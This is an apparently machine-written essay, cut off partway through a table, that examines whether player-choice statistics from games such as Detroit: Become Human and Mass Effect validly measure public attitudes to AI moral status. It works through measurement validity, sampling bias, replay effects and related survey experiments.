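# Do choices in games and interactive fiction validly measure public attitudes to AI moral status?

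## What the data are supposed to measure

Some video games and websites let people decide what happens to a fictional machine, and their makers then publish the share who picked each option. Commentators sometimes treat these choice data as evidence of public attitudes to the moral status of artificial intelligence (AI). A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. An attitude here means a fairly stable evaluation that a person carries from one situation to another.

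One example is a scene in *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game about androids in a near-future city. The player controls Connor, an android who works with the police. The androids' inventor offers Connor information about a case if he will shoot another android, Chloe. If Connor spares her, he learns nothing, according to the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes. Lagrange (2023), in *Individualized Communal Experience*, asked players what they had done the first time. Of the 265 who remembered, 233 (88%) had spared her.

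Whether players' choices can show what people believe about AI depends first on which belief is meant. One such inference would be that most people think AI matters morally because most players spared an AI character. Windows Central made a milder inference, from choices to a character trait, in its headline *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies at heart*. Part of the evidence was that 80% of players of the space trilogy *Mass Effect*, when they had the option, made peace between the geth, a species of machines, and the people who built them.

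### Four readings of one percentage

A high rate of sparing could stand for at least four things:

- **Present status:** the belief that some AI system in existence today has moral status.
- **Conditional status:** the belief that an AI would have moral status if it were sentient, that is, able to have experiences that feel good or bad.
- **Legal protection:** support for laws that protect AI systems or give them rights.
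- **Readiness to bear a cost:** willingness to give up money, time or convenience for an AI.

A person can hold any one of these without the others, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose Mara talks to a companion chatbot every evening. She might think that moral standing comes from relationships, so that her chatbot has it now and a sentient machine nobody knows would not, yet want no law and refuse to pay anything. She might instead think that chatbots feel nothing and that a machine that could feel would count, but that looking after it would be someone else's job and not a matter for the law. She might deny that any machine could ever count, yet support a ban on torturing robots because she fears that people who do it will get used to cruelty. Or she might accept none of these views but keep paying for an old chatbot because she would miss it.

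Some scholars defend Mara's odder positions. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 scholarly items and found that scholars most often cited sentience or consciousness as the criterion for moral consideration. Others proposed autonomy, rationality or virtue, and an influential minority base moral consideration on how people actually treat an entity. The review also records the objection that legal rights are only one way to give an entity moral consideration.

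Survey answers also differ depending on which attitude is measured. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 17% of US adults thought that some current AI is sentient, 64% that sentient AI would deserve respect and 51% that it should have welfare standards. Only 31% supported legal rights in the same survey, according to Gault's *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026). Thinking that an AI deserves respect may not amount to granting it moral status. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found more agreement than disagreement that an AI with subjective experience should be respected and legally protected, but the public was largely divided on whether anyone should protect its welfare for its own sake.

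Conditional status fits the Chloe scene best of the four readings, because the story invites players to think of its androids as having feelings. The scene has little bearing on present AI and none on what the law should be. If the player spares her, Connor, rather than the player, loses information about a fictional case.

### Validity, chance and bias

In *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research*, Ryan, Formosa and colleagues apply to games the vocabulary psychologists use for the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure. They review twenty tests from moral psychology that researchers could give players before or after play, and they treat choices inside the game as a further kind of evidence, which they call response measures. The tests are general-purpose, so none concerns the moral status of machines.

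Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. A valid measure should correlate with other measures of the same thing, so players who say in a questionnaire that a sentient AI would matter should spare Chloe more often than players who say it would not. It should not correlate with things it isn't meant to measure, such as a general habit of being nice to characters. There is already some reason to doubt that sparing Chloe meets this second condition. Holl (2019), in *Rise of the machines*, noted the game's statistics for an early scene in which Connor finds a fish floundering beside a shattered aquarium. Of all players, 64% saved the fish, 6% left it on the floor and the rest never examined it, so 91% of those who faced the choice saved it. Those figures come from a different group of players than Lagrange's, and a fish may well have moral status, so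 the closeness of 91% and 88% proves little. Still, high rescue rates are clearly not unique to androids.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts what people later say or do elsewhere. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. Ryan and colleagues divide external validity into validity for other situations and validity for other populations. A result about Chloe might hold for most players of the game but not for people who never play games. It might also hold for people of every kind, but not when the machine is a customer-service bot with no face.

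All of these presuppose reliability, meaning that the measure gives consistent results. Lagrange reports that among players who replayed the story and remembered both choices, 92 of 211 (44%) treated Chloe differently the second time. Some may have changed their minds about androids, but a more likely explanation is that 185 of the 221 replayers wanted to change a few key decisions and see a different story. The first playthrough is probably the better guide to what a player thinks, but pooling first and later playthroughs into one percentage mixes two different activities.

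A large sample cures only some of these troubles. Random error is the variation that comes from chance, for instance from who happens to land in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a share *p* among *n* randomly drawn people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at 88% and *n* at 265, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Holl notes that 1.5 million people had played the game ten weeks after its release. With *n* at 1.5 million, the margin would be about a twentieth of one point.

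Bias is error in a consistent direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Suppose people who buy a game about androids are ten percentage points more likely to spare one than the average adult. The typical total error is then 10.2 points with 265 players and 10.0 points with 1.5 million, even though the larger sample's estimate looks far more precise.

Surveys of attitudes to AI have this problem too. Sentience Institute compared respondents from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with a sample from the polling company Ipsos. The Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. Recruiting ten times as many Prolific users would only have given a more precise estimate of Prolific users' attitudes. Lagrange recruited mainly through forums for fans of the game and acknowledged a clear bias towards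 them, but suggested that the number of participants might help against social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. This seems mistaken, because if fans shade their answers, recruiting more fans doesn't reduce the bias.

### A model of a recorded choice

A simple model helps to keep the possible influences apart. Suppose that a player spares the machine whenever

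*a* + *d* + *q* + *r* + *e* > 0,

where *a* is the player's attitude, *d* the push that comes from the description of the machine, *q* the push from the form of the question, *r* the push from the role and rewards of the game, and *e* chance. A positive number favours sparing and a negative one favours shooting. The published percentage is the share of sparing choices among people who play and reach the choice. Adding the terms up is a simplification. A player whose view turns on sentience, for instance, will react more strongly than others to a description that suggests feelings.

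*d* is probably large in the Chloe scene. Holl argues that the graphics and story of *Detroit* make its androids seem the social equals of its human characters. If so, some players may spare Chloe because they see her as a person, without thinking about machines.

The two releases of *Mass Effect 3* show how *q* can affect the results. According to Kotaku Australia, 37% of players sided with the geth in the 2013 figures and 27% with their makers, which leaves at most 36% who made peace. In the 2021 re-release, only 11% sided with the geth, but 80% made peace, which also saves the geth. The fall from 37% to 11% is therefore not by itself evidence that sympathy for machines collapsed. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, as Kotaku Australia cautions, but the number who "sided with the machines" depends on how many players could reach, and took, a way out of the choice.

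As for *r*, the game guide PowerPyx reports that sparing Chloe raises the approval of Connor's human partner, Hank, and Hough (2018), in the strategy guide *Detroit*, tells readers who want a particular trophy not to shoot. The information offered in exchange for shooting her is an incentive to shoot. Strategic considerations like these also matter in other games. Melzer and Holl (2020), in *Players’ Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds*, cite an experiment in which people thought aloud while playing *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war, and 54% of their considerations were moral and 46% strategic. The chance term covers things such as a distracted player pressing the wrong button, which Melzer and Holl point out cannot be distinguished from a deliberate choice in a log of choices.

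The result also depends on which players the average includes. In the fish scene, 64% of all players saved the fish, compared with 91% of those who looked.

Two groups of players can make the same choice at the same rate but differ widely in their beliefs about AI moral status. In an invented example, two towns, Northfield and Southfield, have 100 players each, who all play the same scene and can win a trophy for sparing an android. In Northfield, 70 players believe that a sentient AI would have moral status, and all 70 spare the android. Of the 30 who do not believe this, 10 spare it because they dislike bloodshed on screen. In Southfield, only 30 players hold the belief, and all of them spare the android, but so do 50 of the other 70, who want the trophy. In both towns 80% of players spare the android, although the belief is more than twice as common in Northfield.

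In symbols, let *s* be the share who hold the belief, *h* the rate at which holders spare and *k* the rate at which everyone else does. The published percentage is then

*P* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *k*.

That is one equation with three unknowns. If every holder spares, so that *h* is 1, the share who hold the belief could be anything from zero to *P*, which is 80%. It could be higher still if enough holders shoot, whether for the information or to see what happens. The second motive seems rare, at least on a first run. Lagrange's players gave "the worst possible choice to see what would happen" an average rating of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 7.

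### The case for game data

The data still have some advantages over a questionnaire, the most obvious being scale. Sales of *Detroit* had passed 15 million copies by January 2026, according to Quantic Dream's *Detroit* (2026), a press release from the studio, whereas the Sentience Institute survey had 1,344 respondents. A large sample can still be biased, but it allows fine comparisons within one game. If the same people face two scenes, and whatever is unusual about them shifts both results equally, the difference between the results can be informative even when neither percentage is. Holl planned such comparisons, for example between decisions with and without a time limit.

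Games and online dilemmas can also reach people in many countries at low cost. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors to choose whom a self-driving car should spare, drew answers from most of the world's countries, but none of its dilemmas involved a machine with a claim to moral status.

Players also make their choices without an interviewer. Ryan and colleagues warn that on moral questions people tend to give answers they think others will approve of, and that what people say they would do in a hypothetical situation may not match what they do in a real one. A player alone has less reason to seek approval, and makes a decision where a survey respondent only predicts one. But the decision is about a fiction, so it only partly closes the gap between judgment and action.

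Emotional involvement seems to be the advantage that is hardest to reproduce elsewhere. A survey item about sentient AI is abstract, and many respondents may never have considered it before, whereas a player meets a particular android with a face, usually after hours in her world. Lagrange's players rated their immersion at 6.5 out of 7 on average, and their highest-rated reason for their choices, at 5.5, was that they would do the same themselves. Most of these players were fans, so the averages are probably inflated. But Melzer and Holl describe experiments in which players felt guiltier after unjustified violence than after justified violence, which would be odd if they regarded the characters as mere pixels.

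Ryan and colleagues argue that games could be useful to moral psychology, which has plenty of tests of judgment but very few general-purpose measures of moral action, because a game lets people act without hurting anyone. Ryan and colleagues also describe a design that would help solve the equation above, in which players fill in a questionnaire before the game and researchers compare the answers with the players' choices. In one study of *Fallout 3*, answers to a questionnaire on moral values such as care and fairness predicted what players later did. For AI moral status, the questionnaire would need a separate item for each of the four readings. Players would have to complete it before the game, because hours spent as a sympathetic android might change their answers. Researchers could then estimate *h* and *k*, the rates at which believers and everyone else spare the machine, for the players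 they surveyed.

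## How commercial games record choices about androids and machines

Most percentages reported in the press are not accompanied by such a questionnaire. Games count players' choices, and their makers show the totals to players or publish them in infographics. The meaning of these totals depends on how each game counts choices, and the makers have disclosed little about that.

### From a button press to a world statistic

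*Detroit: Become Human* takes place in 2038, when androids do much of the dangerous or tedious work and unemployment has soared. The player alternates between three androids over 32 chapters. Connor hunts "deviants", androids that have developed feelings and a will of their own. Kara, a housekeeper, runs away from her violent owner with Alice, the little girl who lives in his home. Markus, who cares for an elderly painter, comes to lead an android uprising. The player never controls a human, so players always decide an android's fate while playing as another android.

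Some choices appear as a short menu of options, often with a timer. Players can also take a branch of the story less explicitly, by pressing the buttons too slowly in a fight or walking past an object without examining it. At the end of each chapter, the game shows a flowchart of the player's path, with locked boxes for the branches the player missed. The open boxes can also show what share of players worldwide, or of the player's friends, took the same branch. The worldwide shares are the game's world statistics.

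Players can read only the boxes they have opened, so a researcher who wants all the statistics has to play every branch. Holl, who set out to do this, called it extremely complex, because most of the story has several endings and some scenes open only after a particular choice many chapters earlier.

Even a complete set of percentages would not show how many players they represent. Holl asked the studio for this number but had received no answer by the time of writing. The game collected choices through the PlayStation network, and Holl could not assume that every player had contributed. Sales figures are a poor substitute because the 15 million copies that Quantic Dream reports include the PC version, and sales do not show which chapters each owner played.

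Holl also did not know how the game computes the percentages or what it does when one person plays a chapter twice. Lagrange gave this lack of information as a reason to use a questionnaire instead. The treatment of repeat plays can greatly change the percentages even when the players and their opinions stay the same. Suppose 100 people play a scene and all spare an android, and 60 then replay it once and shoot to see what happens. If the game counts only first runs, it will report that 100% spared the android. If it counts every run, it will report 62.5%, and if it keeps only each player's latest run, 40%.

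A fourth possibility is that the game counts players under every option they have ever chosen, so those who tried both would appear under both. Holl's figures for the stranded fish are weak evidence against this. 70% of players examined the fish, and the 64% who saved it and the 6% who left it add up to exactly 70%. If many players had tried both options, the two shares should add up to more. But Holl may have calculated the 70% by adding those shares, and the figures date from August 2018, less than three months after the game's release, when fewer people had replayed it.

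### Players who never faced the choice

The fish also shows how much depends on the denominator, the group of players that a percentage is a percentage of. According to Holl, the world statistics cover everyone who has played the chapter. The published share is therefore a product:

share of all players who saved the fish = share who found it × share of finders who saved it.

Here that is 64% = 70% × 91%.

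The 91% covers only players who found the fish. If every player who missed it would have saved it, the share for all players would be 94%, and if none would have, it would be 64%. The statistics cannot narrow this range, and there is no strong reason to think that players who missed the fish resemble those who found it. An android is holding a girl hostage in the same apartment, and some players may have skipped the search to reach her quickly, which would not suggest that they were indifferent to the fish.

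In a scene about an android, percentages that include players who never met it could be badly misleading. If 30% of a chapter's players spare the android, 10% shoot it and the rest never meet it, a journalist could report that fewer than a third of players showed mercy, even though three quarters of those who met the android spared it.

Statistics for later chapters cover only the players who reached them. David Cage, the game's writer and director, told Lagrange that more than 75% of players finish the studio's games, against an industry average of about 20%. Up to a quarter may therefore stop early, and Kotaku Australia mentions a sizeable group who never finish story-driven games such as *Detroit*. People who find the androids' troubles tedious are probably more likely to stop. Kara and Markus can also die partway through, after which the story continues without them. The statistics for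 Markus's final decisions thus come from players who were interested enough to continue and who kept him alive, through skill, caution or luck.

### Replays

Quantic Dream wanted people to play *Detroit* more than once. PlayStation Blog's *Hands On with Detroit* introduced the game as one "made to be replayed", and Cage later said that players came back because they were shown the branches they had missed, according to PlayStation LifeStyle. By his count, 50 to 60% of players replay at least one branch and 3 to 5% see everything. Players who see everything have to choose the cruel options as well as the kind ones, whatever they think of androids.

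Replays were even more common among the 268 fans who answered Lagrange's questionnaire. Of these, 221 had replayed the game, an average of five times each. If the game counted every playthrough, this group would account for 268 first playthroughs and about 1,100 later ones, so only about a fifth of their recorded choices would come from a first playthrough. The fraction must be higher among ordinary players, but nobody outside the companies knows how much higher.

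This matters because people choose differently when they replay. Lagrange asked replayers about the point where Kara has to accept that Alice is an android too. Of the 217 who remembered their first playthrough, 210 (97%) had kept Kara close to Alice. Of the 202 who remembered both playthroughs, 143 chose differently the second time. Even if all seven who first kept Kara distant switched, at most 66 of the 202 kept her close on the second run. So the share who kept her close to an android child fell from 97% to 33% or less among the same people. Averaging the two runs gives at most 65%, which is far from the share in either run.

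The fans were answering from memory, and how close Kara is to Alice depends on several decisions during the game. But the fans' reasons for replaying explain the drop better than a loss of sympathy for androids would. Of all 268 respondents, 71% wanted to find parts of the flowchart they had missed, 40% wanted to see what happened if a main character died, and 42% regretted some of their choices and wanted a perfect playthrough. Replays can therefore shift the percentages towards cruelty in scenes where most people are kind at first, and towards kindness in scenes where many people make a mistake.

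The world statistics can also influence the choices that feed into them. In Lagrange's sample, 17% had replayed to pick the least popular options, and 7% to pick the most popular ones. A poll would have a similar problem if it showed respondents the current totals and then let them vote again.

### Are players kinder to androids?

Holl and the psychologist André Melzer made the most systematic use of the world statistics in *Moral Minds in Gaming* (2021). They coded decisions throughout the game rather than choosing a few famous scenes. In the plan for such coding that Holl published in 2019, three trained coders independently judge whether each decision is morally relevant. They record who decides, whether a timer is running, and whether the other characters present or affected are humans or androids. They assign each moral decision to a type of concern, such as harm, fairness, loyalty or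 authority, and compare the percentages for options that uphold the concern with those for options that violate it.

By this method, 73.21% of the game's decisions were morally relevant, and situations involving harm and authority were especially common. Players tended to choose the moral option, especially when they were under time pressure or when nonhuman characters were involved. Moini (2024), in *Morality, AI, and Humanity in Detroit*, a student essay on the game, gives the overall share of moral choices in the study as 62.24%.

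The result for nonhuman characters seems the closest of the world statistics to evidence of concern for AI, but it doesn't establish that players treat androids better than people. It compares different scenes, and Quantic Dream's writers did not assign androids and humans to those scenes at random. They wrote a story about an oppressed group, so androids may more often be frightened or helpless, and humans may more often be armed. Players who cared only about protecting victims, whether human or android, could then produce the same result.

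Timers could also make players seem to favor androids. Suppose that half of 20 decisions are timed, and that players choose the good option 70% of the time in timed decisions and 60% in untimed ones, regardless of who is involved. If androids appear in eight of the timed decisions and two of the untimed ones, and humans in the remaining ten, the average is 68% for scenes with androids and 62% for scenes with humans. The six-point difference comes entirely from the timers. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of features that the coders recorded, such as timers, but not of features that nobody coded.

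Holl (2022), in *Moral Decision-Making in Video Games*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that behaviour also varied with the character people were playing. For much of the story, Markus leads other androids and Connor pursues them, so scenes with androids also differ in what the player's role demands.

A "good" choice in a scene with an android isn't always good for the android. The 2019 plan only required an android to be present in the scene. When coders classify a scene under authority, the "good" option may be to follow an order. If Connor obeys the police and hands over a deviant, a coder could reasonably count that as respect for authority, but counting it as concern for AI would be odd.

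The statistics suggest that players were less careless with androids than with humans, the opposite of what we would expect if they regarded androids as mere appliances. This counts against the idea that players set aside their morals as soon as a character is a machine, at least a machine that looks and talks like the ones in *Detroit*, but it doesn't show whether being a machine made any difference to how players treated a character.

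A laboratory experiment filled some of the gaps in the world statistics, because the researchers knew who the players were and watched a single run from each. Holl, Steffgen and Melzer (2022), in *To Kill or Not to Kill*, had 101 people play about 55 minutes of *Detroit*, including the chapter in which Connor can shoot Chloe. In a summary under the same title, Holl and Melzer report that 69% of the choices were moral, with 72% for timed decisions and 65.5% for untimed ones. They acknowledge that this comparison is only quasi-experimental, because the game determines which decisions have a timer. The experiment did not vary whether the other character was human, so it did not test the finding about nonhumans.

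Overall averages also hide a lot of variation between scenes. In the experiment, a clear majority of players chose the moral option in eight of the 13 decisions and the immoral option in two. Players showed no significant preference in the other three. Someone citing a single scene could therefore support opposite conclusions about players' morals, depending on which scene they chose.

The experiment also recorded how each person behaved across several decisions, which the flowchart doesn't show. Individual players made the moral choice anywhere from 22% to 100% of the time. A test for a stable attitude has to follow the same person through different scenes, because separate percentages for each scene don't show how many players were consistent. Suppose the world statistics show that 80% of players spared an android in one scene and 60% in another. The share who spared both could be anything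 from 40% to 60%. If it was 40%, nobody shot both times, but if it was 60%, a fifth of players did.

### The survey in the menu

*Detroit* also has an optional survey outside the story about players' own views. This avoids several of the problems above, since players answer as themselves and don't have to find the question hidden in an apartment. One question is whether they would "consider having a relationship with an android that looks like a human".

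The first published results predate the game's release. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reported that 63% had said yes and 19% no, and that the respondents were all members of the media or influencers with early access. When another of the 12 questions asked what single object they would take to a desert island, a quarter chose pen and paper, which CGMagazine's reviewer took as a sign that the respondents really were writers. Shortly after the release, when ordinary buyers could answer, 67% of responses in Quantic Dream's survey were yes.

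This rise is hard to interpret. The game shows percentages without the number of respondents. If 300 reviewers had answered, the margin of error on their 63% would be about 5.5 points even if they were a random sample of reviewers, so chance alone could explain a four-point change. The mix of respondents also changed, and they may have answered at a different point in the game. CGMagazine describes the survey as coming at the end of the game, whereas reports after the release describe an invitation when players log in. People who have just spent a dozen hours playing as an android may well answer differently from people who have barely started.

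The wording is a bigger problem, because the survey does not define "relationship". CGMagazine's reviewer took it to mean romance and compared the respondents to the hero of the film *Her*, who falls in love with an operating system, but someone else might take it to mean friendship. A yes does not imply, on either reading, that the respondent thinks the android's interests matter. One person could want an android partner because it would make no demands, and another could refuse out of respect, believing that an android made for sale cannot freely consent.

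Other answers from the early respondents show that one can infer little from general friendliness towards machines. Half would let a robot look after their children, and 79% would let a machine operate on them in an emergency, but these questions are mostly about trust and usefulness. In the same survey, 79% agreed that machines would one day be a threat to humanity, so at least some of those who would accept a robot surgeon must have expected machines to become dangerous. None of the questions that CGMagazine reports is about whether an android can be wronged.

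### The geth and their makers

In *Mass Effect 3*, unlike in *Detroit*, the player is a human, Commander Shepard, who is gathering allies against an invasion of the galaxy. Two possible allies, the quarians and the geth, are at war. The geth are machines that the quarians built and later tried to destroy. As the quarian fleet attacks, a geth called Legion wants to upload code that would give every geth a mind of its own. If Shepard stops the upload, the quarians wipe out the geth. If Shepard allows it and the attack continues, the geth wipe out the quarians. Some players can also persuade the fleet to hold its fire, and then both peoples survive.

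BioWare, the studio behind the series, published figures for this choice in 2013 and again in 2021, after re-releasing the trilogy as *Mass Effect Legendary Edition*. For 2021, Kotaku's *Everyone Makes The Same Choices In Mass Effect, Apparently* gives the share who sided with the quarians as 8%, and AIPT's *Almost all of you played a paragon Shepard in Mass Effect* gives it as 9%.

| Outcome | 2013 | 2021 |
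|---|---|---|
| Sided with the geth | 37% | 11% |
| Sided with the quarians | 27% | 8% or 9% |
| Made peace | at most 36% | 80% |
| Geth share among those who took a side | 58% | 55% to 58% |

Support for the quarians fell by about the same proportion as support for the geth. Among players who took a side, the geth's share was 58% (37 out of 64) in 2013 and either 58% (11 out of 19) or 55% (11 out of 20) in 2021, depending on the source. BioWare's figures are whole numbers, so rounding alone could move the later share by two or three points. The main change between the two releases was that more players made peace.

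Players can make peace only if Legion and Tali, a quarian member of Shepard's crew, both survived the second game. The player must also have made enough favourable decisions, such as saving Tali from exile, and built enough of a reputation to be persuasive. In the original release, people who started with the third game generally couldn't make peace, because they had no earlier decisions to carry over. The *Legendary Edition* packaged all three games together, so many more players could reach the scene with the option open.

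TheGamer argued in an opinion piece on the 2021 figures that returning players remembered which options turned out well, and that newcomers could look them up. On this account, players no longer weigh the dilemma but pause, check their phones and pick the option that leads to the best ending.

The rest of BioWare's figures fit this explanation fairly well. In 2021, 96% of players cured a disease that was suppressing the birth rate of the krogan, a warlike alien species. The share who sabotaged the cure had fallen from 8% in 2013 to 4%. About 93% spared the queen of the rachni, an insect-like species that had once nearly overrun the galaxy. Melzer and Holl remark that players tend to spare her even after killing dozens of her people. Neither the krogan nor the rachni are machines, so the 80% who made peace with the geth were probably not expressing special regard for artificial beings. TheGamer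 attributes the lower figure for the geth to the greater difficulty of making peace, so the gap does not show that players cared less about machines.

TheGamer's argument about the rachni queen's return in the third game is less convincing. Among players who had spared her, 93% saved her again. Players who had killed her meet a clone, which turns on Shepard's allies if it lives, and 33% of them saved it. TheGamer infers that these players regretted their first decision and had not looked up the consequences of the second. That may be true of the 33%, but the other 67% killed both the queen and the clone, as one would expect if some players are consistently harsher than others. Unlike the world statistics in *Detroit*, these figures link the same players' decisions across two games. They suggest that something about the player carries over, which could be a moral outlook or a decision to play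 Shepard as ruthless.

There are several reasons to doubt that the steady 55% to 58% for the geth shows a modest, stable preference for the machines over their makers, separate from the effect of the peace option.

The players who took a side in 2021 were a much smaller and more unusual group than in 2013. At least 64% of players in the earlier figures took a side, many of them presumably because they couldn't choose peace. Only about 20% did so in 2021, when the peaceful option was well known. They may have included newcomers who had missed a requirement for peace, people who wanted a tragic story, and veterans trying the one ending they had never seen. If the players fondest of the geth were also the most likely to look up how to save everyone, they would have moved into the peace column, and sympathy for machines would have risen even though the share among the remaining players stayed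 at 58%. If the quarians' most devoted supporters were the ones who looked it up, sympathy for machines would have fallen.

BioWare also counted differently in the two years. The 2013 figures covered players who had reached the credits. Kotaku points out that the 2021 data don't distinguish first-time players from people who have finished the trilogy a dozen times, or show whether several playthroughs on one account were counted separately.

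Siding with the geth also leads to the death of Tali, a companion whom many players have known for three games. In 2021, 96% of players had got her acquitted of treason in *Mass Effect 2*. A player might believe that the geth have at least as much right to live as the quarians and still be unable to choose an option that kills her. Players who have grown attached to Legion have a similar reason to side with the geth. Strategy matters too, since Shepard needs a fleet for the final battle and either side can supply one. Each option therefore combines a people, a friend and an army, and the percentage of players who chose each side doesn't show which of these decided their choice.

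The figures also don't show which side the peacemakers would have chosen if they had been unable to make peace. In 2021, the share of players siding with the geth could have been anywhere from 11%, if all the peacemakers preferred the quarians, to 91%, if they all preferred the geth. For 2013, the range is 37% to 73%. The 2021 figures are therefore weaker evidence of whether players preferred the machines or their makers, because many more players made peace.

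## How the description of a machine changes the choice

Players who choose between the geth and their makers don't have to work out whether a machine can have a mind, because in the story Legion's code will give every geth one. Players of *Detroit* likewise don't have to work out whether its androids have feelings, because the story gives them feelings. Verdict, a technology news site, noted that people in the game treat androids as objects, although the androids "embody and possess human emotions".

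People disagree about whether real machines can feel. When a story establishes that its androids do, a choice to spare one shows at most a conditional attitude, that a machine matters morally if it feels. It doesn't show a categorical attitude, such as the belief that today's chatbots matter morally or that no machine ever will. Someone who is sure that real machines can never feel could still spare every android in *Detroit*, because those androids do feel.

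Let *p* be how likely a person thinks it is that a machine feels, from 0 to 1. Let *v* be the concern they would have for it if it did, and *w* the concern it attracts whether or not it feels, for instance because it has a sweet face. Their total concern is then

*C* = *p* × *v* + *w*.

Suppose Ines and Omar both have a *v* of 50 and a *w* of zero, and each will protect a machine if *C* is above 10. Ines thinks there is a 2% chance that her chatbot feels anything, and Omar thinks the chance is 60%. *C* is therefore 1 for Ines and 30 for Omar, so only Omar would protect the chatbot. In a game whose androids plainly feel, *p* is 1 for both players, and both spare the android. Their choices reflect the *v* they share but not their different estimates of *p* for the chatbot. A third player with a *v* of zero might also spare the android if its face and voice raised *w* above 10. Experiments that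 change the description but keep the choice the same can help separate these quantities.

### Telling people that a robot feels

Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019), in *Saving the robot or the human?*, asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of humans. According to *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post on the study, the individual in the first of two experiments was a human, a robot that looked human or a robot that looked like a machine. Participants also read a story about the robot that was either neutral or gave it human attributes. They were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or the story gave it human attributes. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Radboud University, people were less likely to sacrifice a robot presented as a conscious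 being with its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions.

The second experiment separated feelings from agency, the ability to act on one's own initiative. Describing the robot as having feelings protected it more than describing it as having agency did. The Outline, an online magazine, gives hunger as an example of a feeling that made participants more willing to let strangers die in the robot's place. IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, an article on Nijssen's later doctoral research, likewise reports that a robot's behaviour and emotions matter more than a human appearance.

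Participants also got to know the robot a little in the neutral story, so acquaintance alone can't explain the difference. The blog post reports the direction of the effects but not their size. Even a huge effect wouldn't settle the categorical question, because the experimenters told participants about the robot's feelings. The result is compatible with every participant believing that real robots feel nothing. The headline of another university press release on the study, LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit*, doesn't mention that participants were told about the robot's feelings.

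The difference between feelings and agency also makes games harder to compare. The geth's story is largely about machines with minds and wills of their own, whereas *Detroit* focuses on fear and attachment. If players were harsher to the geth, that could be because of how the geth are described rather than anything about the players.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a description of one machine affects people's views of machines in general. Across four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant. In the second experiment, 256 people read either that Corion had no senses or moods, or that it had both and had recently felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze came through the room. On average, people rated Corion's capacity to feel at 6 out of 100 after the first description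 and 69 after the second.

Participants then answered questions about robots and AIs in general. Those who had read that Corion could feel agreed more that fairness applies to robots and AIs, but only by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. On a set of questions about treating AIs well, such as whether they deserve respect, the difference was about 0.3 points and not statistically significant. The description moved beliefs about Corion by 2.9 standard deviations, but views about AI in general by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two larger experiments found small but statistically significant effects on both general measures. It seems that people can accept that a particular machine feels without changing their views about other machines much.

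Pauketat and colleagues did not ask how people would treat Corion itself, so their results are better evidence about *p* than about *v*. The results also suggest that a writer cannot set *p* to 1 just by saying that a machine has feelings. Participants who had just read that Corion felt intense pleasure rated its capacity to feel at only 69 out of 100 on average. Some players of *Detroit* may also doubt that its androids feel. A player might therefore shoot an android because they don't care what it feels or because they don't believe it feels anything, and the game would record the same choice either way.

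People sometimes infer that a machine has feelings even when its description doesn't mention any. In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, with nothing about emotions. They rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher than participants who read that it could do neither. This effect was much weaker in the later experiments, where the descriptions also stated whether Corion had feelings. So if a game shows a machine acting independently but doesn't describe its inner life, players' choices will partly reflect their own assumptions about what it feels.

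### How far real machines are from Detroit's androids

People rate existing machines very differently from the feeling Corion. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 US adults pictures and two-sentence factual descriptions of real AI systems, animals, people and objects. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 entities. ChatGPT's rating for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure was not significantly different from a rock's. The highest-rated AI was Jennie, a robot puppy made to comfort people, which scored 17 out of 100, far below an ant. An adult human scored 97.

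The participants also rated how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. The average of these ratings, its moral standing, was 36 for Jennie, 18 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, 12 for a rock and 95 for an adult human. Again, every AI scored below an ant. Among the AIs, ratings of the capacity to feel predicted moral standing more than twice as strongly as ratings of planning and self-control, which fits the result of Nijssen and colleagues. But Jennie's score for moral standing was about twice its score for the capacity to feel, so people may have had other reasons for concern, such as the puppy's looks or its usefulness to its owner.

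Corion's 69 and Jennie's 17 come from different questionnaires, and the one about Corion also covered abilities such as sensory perception, so the comparison is rough. But the difference is very large. Chatbots have improved a lot since these ratings, and some people may now rate them higher. Still, the Sentience Institute survey found that few US adults think any current AI is sentient, so most people's *p* for real systems is probably still low, whereas the writers of *Detroit* try to make players' *p* for its androids as high as they can.

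There is also real software behind every fictional android. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey of moral concern for 11 kinds of AI, in which AI video game characters received the least. Players who spare Chloe presumably care about a being that exists only in the story, not about the program that animates her.

### Evidence of feeling, and everything else

Some cues in a description are relevant to moral status because they are evidence that a machine feels. Others, such as a pretty face, a name or sad music, can increase sympathy without being good evidence of feeling. In the formula, relevant cues should raise *p*, while irrelevant ones raise *w*, or raise *p* without good reason.

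*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment on 11 features. This method varies several features at random to estimate how each affects people's choices. Each of 1,163 US adults saw 13 pairs of imaginary "artificial beings" and picked the one they thought it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description listed seven of the features. The table shows how much more often people picked a being with a given feature than one at the comparison level.

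| Feature | Comparison level | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +18.4 |
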